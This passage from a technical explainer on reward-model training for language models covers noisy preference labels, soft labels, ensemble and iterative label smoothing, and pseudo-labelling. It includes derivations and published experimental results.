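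They then sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on either of the weakest two tenths scored below 50% on validation pairs, worse than guessing. Models trained on the next two tenths scored about 50%, and those trained on the rest were useful. Flipping the labels in the weakest fifth made those pairs about as useful as ordinary ones.

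That result shows that the weakest fifth contradicts the rest of the dataset, but not that its labels are wrong. A model trained on labels from a minority with consistent but unusual tastes would also score below chance on the majority's choices, and flipping those labels would also raise its score. Wang and colleagues got stronger evidence of mislabelling by having GPT-4 label validation pairs again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest.

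Pairs with clear preferences can benefit from softer labels too. On the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, training loss with hard labels fell quickly to almost zero while validation loss rose, perhaps because these pairs differ in obvious surface features. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss and improved validation accuracy.

In a second paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the same team (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turned strength directly into labels by setting each label to σ(μ), which gives 99.99% for the refusal, 50.1% for the running questions and 0.3% for the study advice. Since the loss is lowest at d = μ, the new reward model learns to match the ensemble's average margin. The annotator's label affects the new model only through the ensemble, because swapping the two outputs reverses the sign of μ and leaves the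 loss unchanged.

Wang and colleagues optimised 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies against the resulting reward models. They compared each policy with one trained against an ordinary reward model, using GPT-4-turbo as judge and 100 prompts per test. The "adaptive margin" in the table requires wider score gaps for stronger preferences. The first three result columns give wins and losses, and the remainder are ties. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a score of 50 means parity.

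| Change to training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 53.8 |
| Flipped labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 55.2 |
| Flipped labels and adaptive margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52.0 |
| Soft labels, σ(μ) | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 55.3 |

Soft labels clearly helped with harmlessness and summaries, but their lead on helpfulness could be due to chance. Overall, they did about as well as flipping. The soft-label policy's answers on Arena-Hard also averaged 386 tokens, compared with 338 for the ordinary policy, and the judge may have favoured the longer answers.

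The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy on the original validation labels than the models with flipped or softened labels, but it lost that advantage on labels from GPT-4, so choosing a model by its accuracy on the original labels would have meant choosing the wrong one. Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Late in training, policies optimised against the ordinary reward model drifted rapidly and erratically from their starting point, while those optimised against the other models drifted steadily. Steady drift makes training easier to control, but it doesn't rule out overoptimisation.

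### Errors that an ensemble shares

The main objection to ensemble labels is that the members can all be wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues varied only the order of the training pairs, so all ten models were trained on the same mistakes. In the three-option example, every member would be trained on option 3's lucky win and none on a comparison that contradicted it.

Bias is a more serious problem. If annotators prefer a longer but worse answer 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, the ensemble would learn to favour that answer too, and the 40% of labels that favour the better one would have a negative strength. Flipping them all would make the biased preference unanimous. The policy experiments limited this danger by flipping only the weakest pairs. Labels of σ(μ) would leave the bias at 60%, which is a reason to prefer them to flipping.

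The best reply is the GPT-4 check. GPT-4 did not learn from this ensemble's training run, yet it agreed with the ensemble over the annotator on about 84% of the 500 most doubtful validation pairs. This is good evidence that the ensemble finds careless mistakes, but weaker evidence about bias, because GPT-4 may share the annotators' taste for length or confident phrasing. Wang and colleagues report that people largely agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on the policies, but such biases come from people in the first place. Training the ensemble members on different annotators' labels would be a better test.

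### Rates from the model's own record

Confidence-aware label smoothing, the method of Huang and colleagues, groups pairs during training by how far the model's predicted preference is from 50%. Each group's smoothing rate is the fraction of its labels that have contradicted the model's choice. For example, if labels contradict 30% of predictions of about 80%, pairs in that group get e = 0.3. The developer sets a starting rate and the number of observations needed to change it. The method needs no ensemble and adds almost no computation, because ordinary training already produces the predictions.

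Huang and colleagues derive the rule by asking which rate brings the training step from a single label closest to the step that the true preference would give. Let q be the share of people who prefer the first output. With smoothing, the target for that output is 1 − e with probability q and e otherwise, so its average squared error is

q(1 − e − q)² + (1 − q)(e − q)².

This is smallest at e = 2q(1 − q), or 0.48 for a 60–40 pair. If the aim is instead for the soft label to equal q as often as possible, the best rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q, or 0.40. The method estimates this second rate, which gave the lowest average test loss in simulated regressions where the researchers knew every true probability, though the first rate gave more consistent results.

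The method also has a drawback, which follows from a theorem in the same paper. With unlimited data and correctly estimated rates, the model's prediction converges to 1 − 2q + 2q² when q is above one half. A 60–40 pair therefore ends up at 52–48, because the votes already reflect the disagreement and smoothing each vote by 0.4 counts it a second time. A 90–10 pair ends up at 82–18. The margin shrinks from 0.41 to 0.08 for the 60–40 pair and from 2.20 to 1.52 for the 90–10 pair. This method nearly erases small margins but never reduces a large one by more than 0.69, whereas fixed-rate smoothing mostly compresses large margins.

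The estimated rates are also reliable only if the model has not memorised its labels. On the first pass through the data, the model predicts each pair before training on it, so the prediction is a fair test. On later passes, a model that has memorised the labels will agree with them, so the estimated rate will fall just when the model needs more smoothing. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass and a 15-billion-parameter model for two.

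They tested policies trained by direct preference optimisation. With both models, the method won more comparisons than it lost against the same training with a fixed rate, whether GPT-4 or a separate reward model judged the answers. The comparisons covered only finished policies, so they did not test whether quality fell at some point as optimisation continued. Zhu and colleagues take learning from predictions further by letting the model being trained rewrite the labels.

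### Smoothing towards the nearest category

Graded labels also require choosing where to move the probability removed from the top category. In *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rate single responses on three levels of helpfulness and two of harmlessness, and assign each of the six combinations a reward, from 1 for helpful and harmless to −3 for unhelpful and harmful. A language model playing various characters, such as a strict scientist and an impulsive teenager, simulates the crowd whose ratings form the label.

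When all annotators pick the same category, Li and colleagues use targeted smoothing, which moves 0.1% of the probability to the next most likely category. Ordinary smoothing would spread it over all the other categories, labelling a harmless response as slightly harmful. Li and colleagues prove that targeted smoothing distorts the label less, where distortion is the probability moved times the difference in reward. For a helpful and harmless response, the distortion is 0.0005 if the 0.1% goes to the neighbouring category and 0.0022 if it is spread evenly. The proof assumes that the next most likely category is also the closest in reward. If the next most likely category were "unhelpful and harmful", targeted smoothing would produce a distortion of 0.004, more than spreading the probability evenly.

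The effect on the reward is tiny at this rate, and the policy experiments vary the reward model's loss without isolating the effect of smoothing. In a choice between two outputs, there is only one other category, so targeted and ordinary smoothing are identical.

### Tests with injected label noise

By adding errors to reliable labels, researchers can test whether a method copes with mistakes when they know the correct answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, using single responses rated good or bad. They flipped labels in three training sets and left the test sets clean.

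SelectiveRM discards suspicious labels instead of softening them. It matches labels to predicted scores for responses with similar meanings. The penalty for a match grows with the difference in meaning and with the disagreement between label and score. The method keeps the matches with the lowest penalties, up to a chosen fraction of the total, and labels left unmatched have no effect on that training step. The best fraction to keep was roughly one minus the flip rate, so with 20% of labels flipped, a developer would keep about 80%.

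The table gives the mean squared error on the clean test sets, where lower is better. Forward correction adjusts the model's predictions for an estimated noise rate, much as random-answer mixing does. Negative label smoothing moves labels away from an even split, as Chowdhury and colleagues' correction does. ILDE estimates a separate soft label for each example.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
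|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Negative label smoothing, which uses one rate for all examples, achieved roughly half to two-thirds of SelectiveRM's improvement over ordinary training. ILDE, which gives each example its own soft label, achieved 84% to 92% of that improvement, so SelectiveRM, which discards labels, did only slightly better than softening them one by one. All the methods also benefited from other preference data, because Pan and colleagues trained a small network on representations from an existing reward model that had already learned from such data.

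Pan and colleagues also optimised policies with reinforcement learning and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to score their safety. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SelectiveRM raised the score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT and from 0.658 to 0.684 on DAN. ILDE achieved between half and three-quarters of each gain. The researchers acknowledge that SelectiveRM could fail when errors systematically resemble a real preference, so it has the same weakness to bias as the ensemble.

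Afsharrad and colleagues' method learns from data how large a margin each grade should imply, instead of assigning each grade a fixed soft label. Averaged over three base models and two datasets, it scored 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.8% for fixed soft labels. Fixed soft labels also did worse on average than two other simple ways of using grades, although they gave the best result for one base model on one dataset. The study measured only the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of optimised policies.

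The learned method seemed robust to noise, though most of the corrupted grades did not reverse a preference. When the researchers shifted grades by one level, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% at corruption rates from 25% to 100%, compared with 84.3% on clean labels. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, so the grades kept nearly all the information about which output was better. Replacing grades at random is a harder test, but accuracy matched the clean result with 25% of grades replaced, and the model still learned something useful at 50%. A random grade on the seven-point scale favours the wrong output three times in seven, so those rates reversed only about 11% and 21% of preferences, well below the 40% that Chowdhury and colleagues flipped.

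## Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' iterative data smoothing repeatedly updates the label of each comparison while the reward model trains, whereas Huang and colleagues use a model's record to set the smoothing rate for whole groups of pairs. Iterative data smoothing starts with the annotators' hard labels and softens each one according to the reward model's current prediction. Zhu and colleagues designed it for the failure in the three-option example, where one chance win makes maximum likelihood rank a worthless option first.

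### The two updates

List the recorded winner of each comparison first, so that d_i is the margin in comparison i. The label y_i is the target probability for that winner and starts at 1. Each epoch then has two steps:

1. Train the reward model on the current labels with learning rate α. The loss is the average over all n comparisons of −y_i log σ(d_i) − (1 − y_i) log σ(−d_i).
2. Move each label a fraction β of the way towards the new prediction: y_i ← (1 − β)·y_i + β·σ(d_i).

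Here β is a step size for labels, not the weight of a KL penalty. The steps repeat until the scores converge. The method only requires storing one extra number per comparison and making a prediction to update it.

Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 in their experiments with language models, so the model's predictions quickly replace the original labels. If the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the model gives the winner only a 30% chance, the label falls to 0.51 and carries almost no preference into the second epoch. The annotator's original label makes up 30% of the updated label after one update, 9% after two and under 3% after three, and the rest comes from the model's past predictions.

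The method can be applied to rankings of several outputs if developers split them into pairs and give each pair its own label. Zhu and colleagues also consider a loss that treats a ranking as a whole. The version of this loss that agrees with the pairwise method requires a soft label for every possible order, and nine outputs have 362,880 orders.

### What a single gradient step does

Developers had already found that reward models do best after about one epoch, and Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that if each option has its own score and all scores start equal, then after one gradient step the difference between two options' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the three-option example with the lucky result, option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, for a net of 461, while option 2 has −462 and option 3 has +1. One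 step therefore ranks option 1 first by a wide margin, whereas training to convergence would have ranked option 3 first.

Ranking options by net wins (wins minus losses) favours those that annotators compared often. This helps keep options that won a few comparisons by luck from ranking too high, but it can also put a weaker option above a stronger one. For example, an option that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins and outranks one that won 95 of 100, which has 90. One gradient step also leaves the scores far from any good estimate of the true rewards. An epoch of real training contains many gradient steps, so the theorem is only a rough guide to why one epoch works.

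Stopping after one epoch remains common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that one epoch gave better results than longer schedules for its 72-billion-parameter reward model. Iterative data smoothing aims to limit overfitting, as early stopping does, while letting well-measured scores keep improving.

### Two speeds

The argument for the method depends on how fast scores and labels move. If a pair accounts for m of the n comparisons, its two scores move apart at a speed proportional to α·m/n, so the scores of a pair with a thousand comparisons move apart a thousand times as fast as those of a pair with one. Labels move at speed β regardless of how often annotators compared the pair.

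Zhu and colleagues choose the step sizes so that β lies between the speeds at which scores change for common and rare pairs. The scores for a common pair reach a good fit before its labels have changed much, whereas the labels for a rare pair change first. The scores start out equal, so the model initially predicts 50% for the recorded winner. A rare pair's label therefore moves towards 0.5 before the scores have changed much, and by the time they could fit the original label, it no longer contains a preference to learn.

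The second half of their Theorem 3.3 makes the claim about common pairs precise. Let μ be the share of comparisons that the first option won, n the number of comparisons of that pair and T the training time. If βT is at most a small number ε, the predicted probability at time T differs from μ by no more than the larger of

2(1 − e^(−ε)) and exp(−μ(1 − μ)αnT).

For μ = 0.731, setting βT = 0.01 and αnT = 20 makes both terms about 0.02, so the model's prediction is within two percentage points of the observed share.

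The aim resembles that of pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious low estimate instead of a best guess. In earlier work, the same three researchers proposed pessimistic maximum likelihood, which fits the scores as usual and then lowers each one according to its uncertainty. The deduction for option a is λ_a/√n, where λ_a is the length of a's column in the matrix (L + εI)^(−1/2). Each diagonal entry of L is the fraction of comparisons that involve that option, each off-diagonal entry is minus the fraction that compare that pair, and ε is a small constant. They proved that a policy chosen this way approaches the best possible reward if the best option appears in a fixed share of comparisons and all scores stay within known bounds.

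Neither the bound nor the deduction carries over well to neural networks, whose scores can grow without limit and whose confidence intervals take a lot of computation to estimate. The deduction fails even in the three-option example, where it is at most 0.33 larger for option 3 than for option 1. That is too small to change the ranking if maximum likelihood has put option 3 ahead by 10 or by infinity. Iterative data smoothing instead changes the labels, before any score can grow too large.

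### A theorem in which every score becomes equal

The first half of Theorem 3.3 is less encouraging. According to Zhu and colleagues, if training continues for long enough, both options in a pair end with the same score and the label ends at 0.5. Their Theorem B.1 extends this to any number of options with unlimited data. The method would then learn the right answer and later lose it, so someone would have to stop training before that happens.

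That conclusion depends on a simplification in the analysis, which uses one label for all comparisons of a pair. In the 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2, option 1 won 731. The shared label y is the target probability for whichever option won the comparison, and it moves towards the predicted probability that *option 1* wins. This is correct for the comparisons that option 1 won. For the 269 that option 2 won, the model should give option 2 a probability of about 27%, but the label moves towards 73%.

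Once y has reached 0.731, the average target for option 1 is 0.731 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.607. The score gap shrinks to match this target, which lowers y, and the target falls again. The process stops only at 0.5. Confidence-aware label smoothing applies the same formula only once to shrink preferences.

As Zhu and colleagues published it, the algorithm gives each comparison its own label, which follows the prediction for that comparison's winner. This leads to a quite different outcome.

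### Where training ends with a label for each comparison

The derivation below does not appear in Zhu and colleagues' paper. It assumes a table of scores that all start at zero, a loss averaged over all n comparisons, and steps small enough to treat training as continuous in time.

First, consider the scores. The slope of the loss for comparison i with respect to its margin is −(y_i − σ(d_i))/n. Call y_i − σ(d_i) the push of that comparison. It raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the score r_k of option k changes at the rate

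dr_k/dt = (α/n) × [sum of pushes where k won − sum of pushes where k lost].

Second, consider the labels. Each one moves towards its prediction at the rate

dy_i/dt = −β·(y_i − σ(d_i)).

The same push appears in both equations. The second gives push = −(1/β)·dy_i/dt, and putting this into the first gives

dr_k/dt = −(α/(nβ)) × d/dt [sum of y_i where k won − sum of y_i where k lost].

Write S_k for the quantity in the last bracket, the signed sum of option k's labels. Since r_k changes at −α/(nβ) times the rate of S_k, the combination

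(n/α)·r_k + S_k/β

never changes during training. Whatever an option gains in score, its labels lose in a fixed proportion.

At the start, r_k is 0 and every label is 1. With c = α/(nβ), the score at any later time is therefore

r_k = c × [sum of (1 − y_i) where k won − sum of (1 − y_i) where k lost].

Training comes to rest when every push is zero, which means y_i = σ(d_i) for every comparison. In comparisons that k won, 1 − σ(d_i) is one minus k's predicted chance of winning. In those it lost, 1 − σ(d_i) is k's predicted chance itself. The bracket then adds up to k's actual wins minus its predicted wins:

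r_k = c × (actual wins of k − wins of k that the final scores predict).

This is also the condition for the minimum of a familiar loss. Add a squared penalty to the ordinary hard-label loss, to get

−Σ log σ(d_i) + (1/2c)·Σ r_k².

Its derivative with respect to r_k is −(actual wins − predicted wins) + r_k/c, which is zero exactly when the equation above holds. Dividing the penalised loss by n turns its first term into the average loss and its second into (β/2α)·Σ r_k². The penalised loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum.

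It remains to check that training reaches this point. Let

G = Σ [y_i log y_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − y_i)] + (1/2c)·Σ r_k².

Since raising y_i lowers the winner's score by c and raises the loser's by c, the derivative of G with respect to y_i is log[y_i/(1 − y_i)] − d_i. Multiplying by dy_i/dt and summing gives

dG/dt = −β·Σ (log[y_i/(1 − y_i)] − d_i)·(y_i − σ(d_i)).

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, because the first is positive exactly when y_i exceeds σ(d_i). So G falls until every label equals its prediction. G is convex and has a single minimum.

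When run to convergence, iterative data smoothing on a table of scores is maximum likelihood with a squared penalty, which statisticians call ridge or L2-regularised logistic regression. It doesn't make all scores equal and doesn't need early stopping. The penalty is equivalent to assuming beforehand that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance c, so c represents how widely the developer expects true rewards to vary. The result for one gradient step, the net-wins rule, has a similar form: α/n times the difference between an option's actual wins and half its comparisons, which is the number of wins equal scores would predict.

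Part of the derivation holds for any reward model, including a neural network. A comparison's pushes over the whole of training sum to (1 − final label)/β, which can't exceed 1/β. Each comparison's total influence is therefore limited, unlike under hard labels, and the limit is higher when β is smaller. Only the step from limited influence to a squared penalty on scores requires a tabular reward model. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the same algebra gives a squared penalty on the distance between the final and initial weights.

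### The three-option example again

With c = 0.1 and the unlucky result, in which option 3 beat option 1, training ends with scores of about 0.46 for option 1, −0.52 for option 2 and 0.06 for option 3. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring option now chooses option 1, which label smoothing at a fixed rate could not achieve.

The result is easy to check with the formula. Option 3 won its only comparison, and under the final scores it had a 40% chance of winning, so its surplus is 0.6 wins and its score is 0.06. A single comparison could not have raised its score above 0.1. Option 2 won 269 comparisons against a predicted 274.2, a deficit of 5.2. The gap between options 1 and 2 is 0.97, close to the true 1.0, so smoothing has only slightly reduced the gap for this well-measured pair.

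The expected loss on a fresh comparison of options 1 and 3 is 0.62, compared with 2.2 under smoothing at 5% and 0.58 for the true scores. A policy that starts from an even split with a KL weight of 1 picks option 1 in 49% of cases. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raises that to 98%, so heavier optimisation increases the true reward. The method also protects against many rare options at once. If ten worthless options had each beaten option 1 once, option 1 would still score 0.21 and each of the ten would score about 0.05.

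All of this depends on c. The table gives the final scores in the same example for four values.

| c | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | −0.52 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.45 |
| 10 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.49 |

Above about c = 0.66, option 3 ranks first again. Below 0.1, the penalty starts to shrink the gap between options 1 and 2, which a thousand comparisons had established. A developer would normally tune c on held-out comparisons, but in this example the expected held-out loss is only about 0.00005 lower at c = 0.1 than at c = 1. A test set as large as the training set could not reliably detect that difference, even though c = 0.1 leads an optimiser to the best option and c = 1 leads it to a worthless one.

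The value of c also depends on how the training code batches comparisons and how often it updates the labels. The formula c = α/(nβ) assumes that every gradient step uses all n comparisons. If each epoch instead uses batches of B comparisons and the labels are updated once per epoch, c is roughly α/(Bβ). With full batches and fixed step sizes, collecting more data with the same mix of pairs leaves the shrinkage of common pairs unchanged, so α/β has to grow with the dataset for the scores to approach the observed shares.

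### Caution or neutrality

The squared penalty pulls the estimated rewards of rarely compared options towards zero from both sides, so an unfamiliar option is treated as average rather than bad. This differs slightly from Zhu and colleagues' description of the method as implicitly penalising rarely compared options.

The difference is clearer when we add back the fourth option, which has a true reward of 4 and won 953 of its 1,000 comparisons with option 1. At c = 0.1, the final scores are 2.05 for option 4, 0.04 for option 3, −0.58 for option 1 and −1.50 for option 2. Option 4 is correctly ranked first, but option 3 ranks above option 1, which is truly better, after one lucky win against it. Had option 3 lost that comparison, it would score −0.06 and option 1 would score −0.54, so option 3 would still rank above option 1. A pessimistic method would rank option 3 last until annotators had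 compared it more often.

Giving unfamiliar options a neutral score is often good enough when an optimiser only has to find the top option. In a table of scores, every comparison raises one score by as much as it lowers another, so the scores always sum to zero and some well-measured option usually scores clearly higher than the unfamiliar ones. A neural network doesn't guarantee a neutral score for unfamiliar outputs. The score it gives them depends on its features and starting weights, and a policy under optimisation may well find strange outputs with high scores.

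The method also does not correct bias. In the earlier length example, with a thousand comparisons and c = 0.1, it would reduce the longer answer's undeserved lead only from 0.41 to 0.40.

### Weighting comparisons instead of softening them

Concerned by the theorem about equal scores, Zhu and colleagues propose a second version. It keeps the hard labels and multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight, max(2c_i − 1, 0), where c_i is now a confidence that starts at 1 and moves towards the model's prediction at speed β. When the model gives two options equal scores, c_i is near 0.5 and the weight is near 0. Theorem B.1 shows that, with unlimited data, the true rewards are a resting point of this version.

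In preliminary experiments it nevertheless overfitted and did worse than the first version. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that results for unlimited data are a poor guide to small samples. Tracing a single comparison through the updates suggests a more specific cause. After option 3 wins by luck, its score is above option 1's, so the confidence stays above 0.5 and the weight stays positive. A hard label with any positive weight keeps widening the gap between the two scores indefinitely, so smaller weights delay the runaway score but don't prevent it.

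Estimates for common pairs also go wrong if each comparison has its own confidence and the winner is listed first. The 269 comparisons that option 2 won would soon have confidences below 0.5 and weights of zero. The remaining 731, all won by option 1, would then push option 1's lead towards infinity. The second version has the better theorem because the theorem again assumes a value shared across the pair.

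### Experiments with ten and twenty options

Zhu and colleagues tested the first version on larger variants of the three-option example, with 10 and 20 options and only 60 comparisons. They set α to 0.01 and β to 0.001 and compared the method with maximum likelihood and pessimistic maximum likelihood. The test loss, averaged over all pairs of options, eventually rose for both of those methods, but with iterative data smoothing it fell and then levelled off. They then computed the best policy at many strengths of KL penalty, starting from a policy that chooses evenly among the options. As the penalty weakened, the true reward rose to its maximum with iterative data smoothing, but rose and then fell with the other two methods.

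The method reached the best option at convergence, which fits the derivation with separate labels better than the theorem in which scores become equal. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers ran only one random seed, which they say kept the plot readable. Whether maximum likelihood fails also depends on chance. In the three-option example, the lone comparison misleads it only 27% of the time. One draw of 60 comparisons can show that iterative data smoothing can succeed where maximum likelihood fails, but not how often it does.

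The strength of the regularisation is also unclear. If each gradient step used all 60 comparisons, the step sizes give c = 0.17. If the steps used one comparison at a time and the labels moved once per epoch, c is about 10. In the three-option example, the point at which the lucky option wins lies between those two values.

### Experiments with language models

The larger experiments follow the gold-reward design. As the gold model, Zhu and colleagues used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They used it to relabel the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, so the labels contained realistic random disagreement. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels, using a learning rate of 0.00001 and β = 0.7.

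The reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training. With iterative data smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it converged. Larger models gained more after the first epoch, and the researchers suggest this may be because their predictions made better labels.

A bad batch of rewritten labels can damage the model, so the researchers found it helpful to go back to the best checkpoint, judged by validation loss, at the end of each epoch. This makes the loss curves harder to interpret, because they will tend to fall steadily when the procedure undoes any epoch that raises the validation loss. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they also did this in the ordinary runs.

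The policy experiments avoid this problem. For both methods, the researchers used the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so the baseline already benefited from early stopping. They then optimised a 125-million-parameter policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty weighted at only 0.001. The gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps when the policy was trained against the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one. This is the most direct evidence in the literature on label softening that changing the labels can delay or prevent overoptimisation, not just improve a reward model's fit.

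On a second dataset, of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), ordinary training hardly reduced test accuracy, and the two methods differed little in loss or accuracy. The resulting policies still differed significantly in gold reward, so reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality.

Two things could produce such a result even if the reward model ranks outputs no better. First, a penalty on scores makes them smaller, and with a fixed KL weight, smaller scores keep the policy closer to its starting point. Zhu and colleagues measure the onset of overoptimisation in training steps, and a policy that moves more slowly would overoptimise later by that measure. Plotting the gold score against KL divergence would show whether this explains the result. Second, the result could be due to chance, since the paper does not report how much results for language models varied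 between seeds.

### The missing comparison

The January 2024 version of the paper compares iterative data smoothing with maximum likelihood and, for the small simulations, with pessimistic maximum likelihood. It includes no reward model with a squared penalty on its scores or weights, and none with label smoothing at a fixed rate. The first omission is important because, as derived above, a plain squared penalty on a table of scores reaches the same end point as iterative data smoothing, with one setting to tune instead of two step sizes and no labels to rewrite. If the equivalence held roughly for neural networks, adding one term to the loss would give the gains seen in the experiments.

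It may not hold even roughly, because with β = 0.7 the labels move in large jumps, not the small steps that the derivation assumes. A network also shares its parameters between comparisons, so by the second epoch a label reflects what the model has learned from thousands of similar pairs. This lets iterative data smoothing detect mistaken labels, which a penalty on scores can't do. A label that the rest of the data contradicts loses most of its influence after one update, while one that the rest supports barely changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether this matters in practice, independently replicated the results, or used the method as a baseline in a later study.

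A related method has done well on process reward models, a different kind of reward model that scores each step in a piece of reasoning. Developers often label a step automatically by checking whether continuations from it reach the right answer. These labels are noisy, because a policy can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, sampled eight continuations per step and used a language model to discard successes that came from later self-correction. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model in several rounds, replacing the current label with the model's score wherever the two differed by more than a threshold. The threshold fell from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds.

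On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, the average F1 score was 30.4 with the raw labels, 44.3 after the language model's corrections and 57.4 after the rounds of relabelling. Choosing the best of eight answers by reward gave smaller gains, from 71.5% to 74.7% to 75.9% correct, while taking the most common of the eight gave 75.8%. The final model had three more rounds of training than the first, which may explain part of its lead. Xie and colleagues did not use it for reinforcement learning.

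The rule of Xie and colleagues corrects different labels from iterative data smoothing. It keeps any label that is roughly in line with the model's prediction and replaces the others completely, whereas Zhu and colleagues soften every label in proportion to its gap from the prediction. If an option won its only comparison by chance and the model has already memorised that result, the label would match the prediction, so the rule would leave it unchanged. The rule is better suited to data in which the wrong labels are a minority contradicted by other labels, which is the kind of error the first round of corrections was meant to fix.

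### Learning from a finished model

Training on a model's own predictions is an older idea known as distillation. A teacher model labels data with probabilities, called soft labels, and a student model learns from them. In self-distillation, the student has the same size and structure as the teacher. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that soft labels can benefit even these students. In a version they credit to Furlanello and colleagues (2018), a new student starts training once the teacher has reached its lowest evaluation loss, and then becomes the teacher for the next student.

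Distillation takes its labels from a finished model, while iterative data smoothing changes them as the model learns. In the three-option example, a teacher trained until option 3 leads by 10 would label the lone comparison 0.99995, and the student would learn the same mistake. If the model is a table of scores, a student trained to convergence on its teacher's probabilities reproduces the teacher's scores. Any benefit of self-distillation must therefore come from stopping the teacher early or from parameters that examples share. Wang and colleagues distilled from an ensemble when they took the labels σ(μ) from ten reward models, and their method has the same weakness.

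### Turning predictions into hard labels

Pseudo-labelling also trains a model on its own predictions, but usually to make use of pairs that no annotator has labelled. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a generative reward model, like GRAM, and first trains it on a small labelled set. The model then predicts the winner of each unlabelled pair, and predictions with a probability of at least 0.8 become hard labels. The next round trains on the original and new labels together, and the cycle repeats.

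Pseudo-labelling does the opposite of smoothing. A prediction of 80% corresponds to a margin of 1.39. Iterative data smoothing would move the label towards 0.8, which is fitted exactly by that margin. Pseudo-labelling turns the prediction into a label of 1, so the next round of training widens the margin without limit. The threshold excludes uncertain predictions but lets confident mistakes through. For example, option 3's lead of 10 under maximum likelihood would pass any practical threshold. With c = 0.1, the final scores from iterative data smoothing give option 1 a 60% chance against option 3, which would be too low to pass.

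Even so, pseudo-labels raised accuracy substantially when annotated data was scarce. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model started with a quarter of the labels and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a sixteenth.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Small labelled set only | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| After one round of pseudo-labels | 55.3% | 79.0% |
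| After two rounds | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| After three rounds | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| All the true labels | 65.8% | 86.2% |

With Llama 3, three rounds closed nearly nine-tenths of the accuracy gap between training on the small labelled set and training on the full one. He and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the effect of sharpened labels on an optimised policy is unknown. A model that becomes more confident in its existing predictions, including wrong ones, could well give an optimiser larger errors to exploit.

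Self-training did not correct an apparent bias in the Gemma model. The researchers note that in RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, the better answer tends to be the simpler one. Gemma's accuracy on these comparisons was 36%, well below chance, after training on the small labelled set, and it was still 36% after three rounds of pseudo-labels. Training on all the true labels raised it to only 37.5%, so the problem seems to come more from the labels or the model's small size than from the method. The Llama model, by contrast, improved from 41% to 59%.

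Later work has kept the cycle and tried to limit its errors. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) is based on the claim that retraining on confident predictions helps as long as the first model is right more than half the time. Its third round focuses on pairs that are hard for the model to separate, to avoid overfitting to easy ones. The resulting accuracy came close to or exceeded that of training on all the human labels. But a model that is right about most pairs can still be consistently wrong when the better answer is shorter, and retraining on its confident predictions would then reinforce the error.

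*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning the preferences of individual users, also alternates between training and relabelling. It resets the reward model to random weights before each round and uses only the human-labelled comparisons to calibrate the model's confidence. Because of the reset, mistakes can carry over between rounds only through the pseudo-labels, not through the weights. Iterative data smoothing has no such reset, so it relies on limiting how far any one comparison can move the model.

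## Why perturbing inputs acts as a regulariser

Softened labels limit how far one comparison can push the scores of its two outputs. But optimised policies mostly produce outputs that no annotator compared. A reward model scores these by their resemblance to training outputs, so their scores depend heavily on how sensitive the model is to changes in an output. Perturbing inputs during training, by adding noise or rewording them, affects this sensitivity.

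### A neighbourhood around each example

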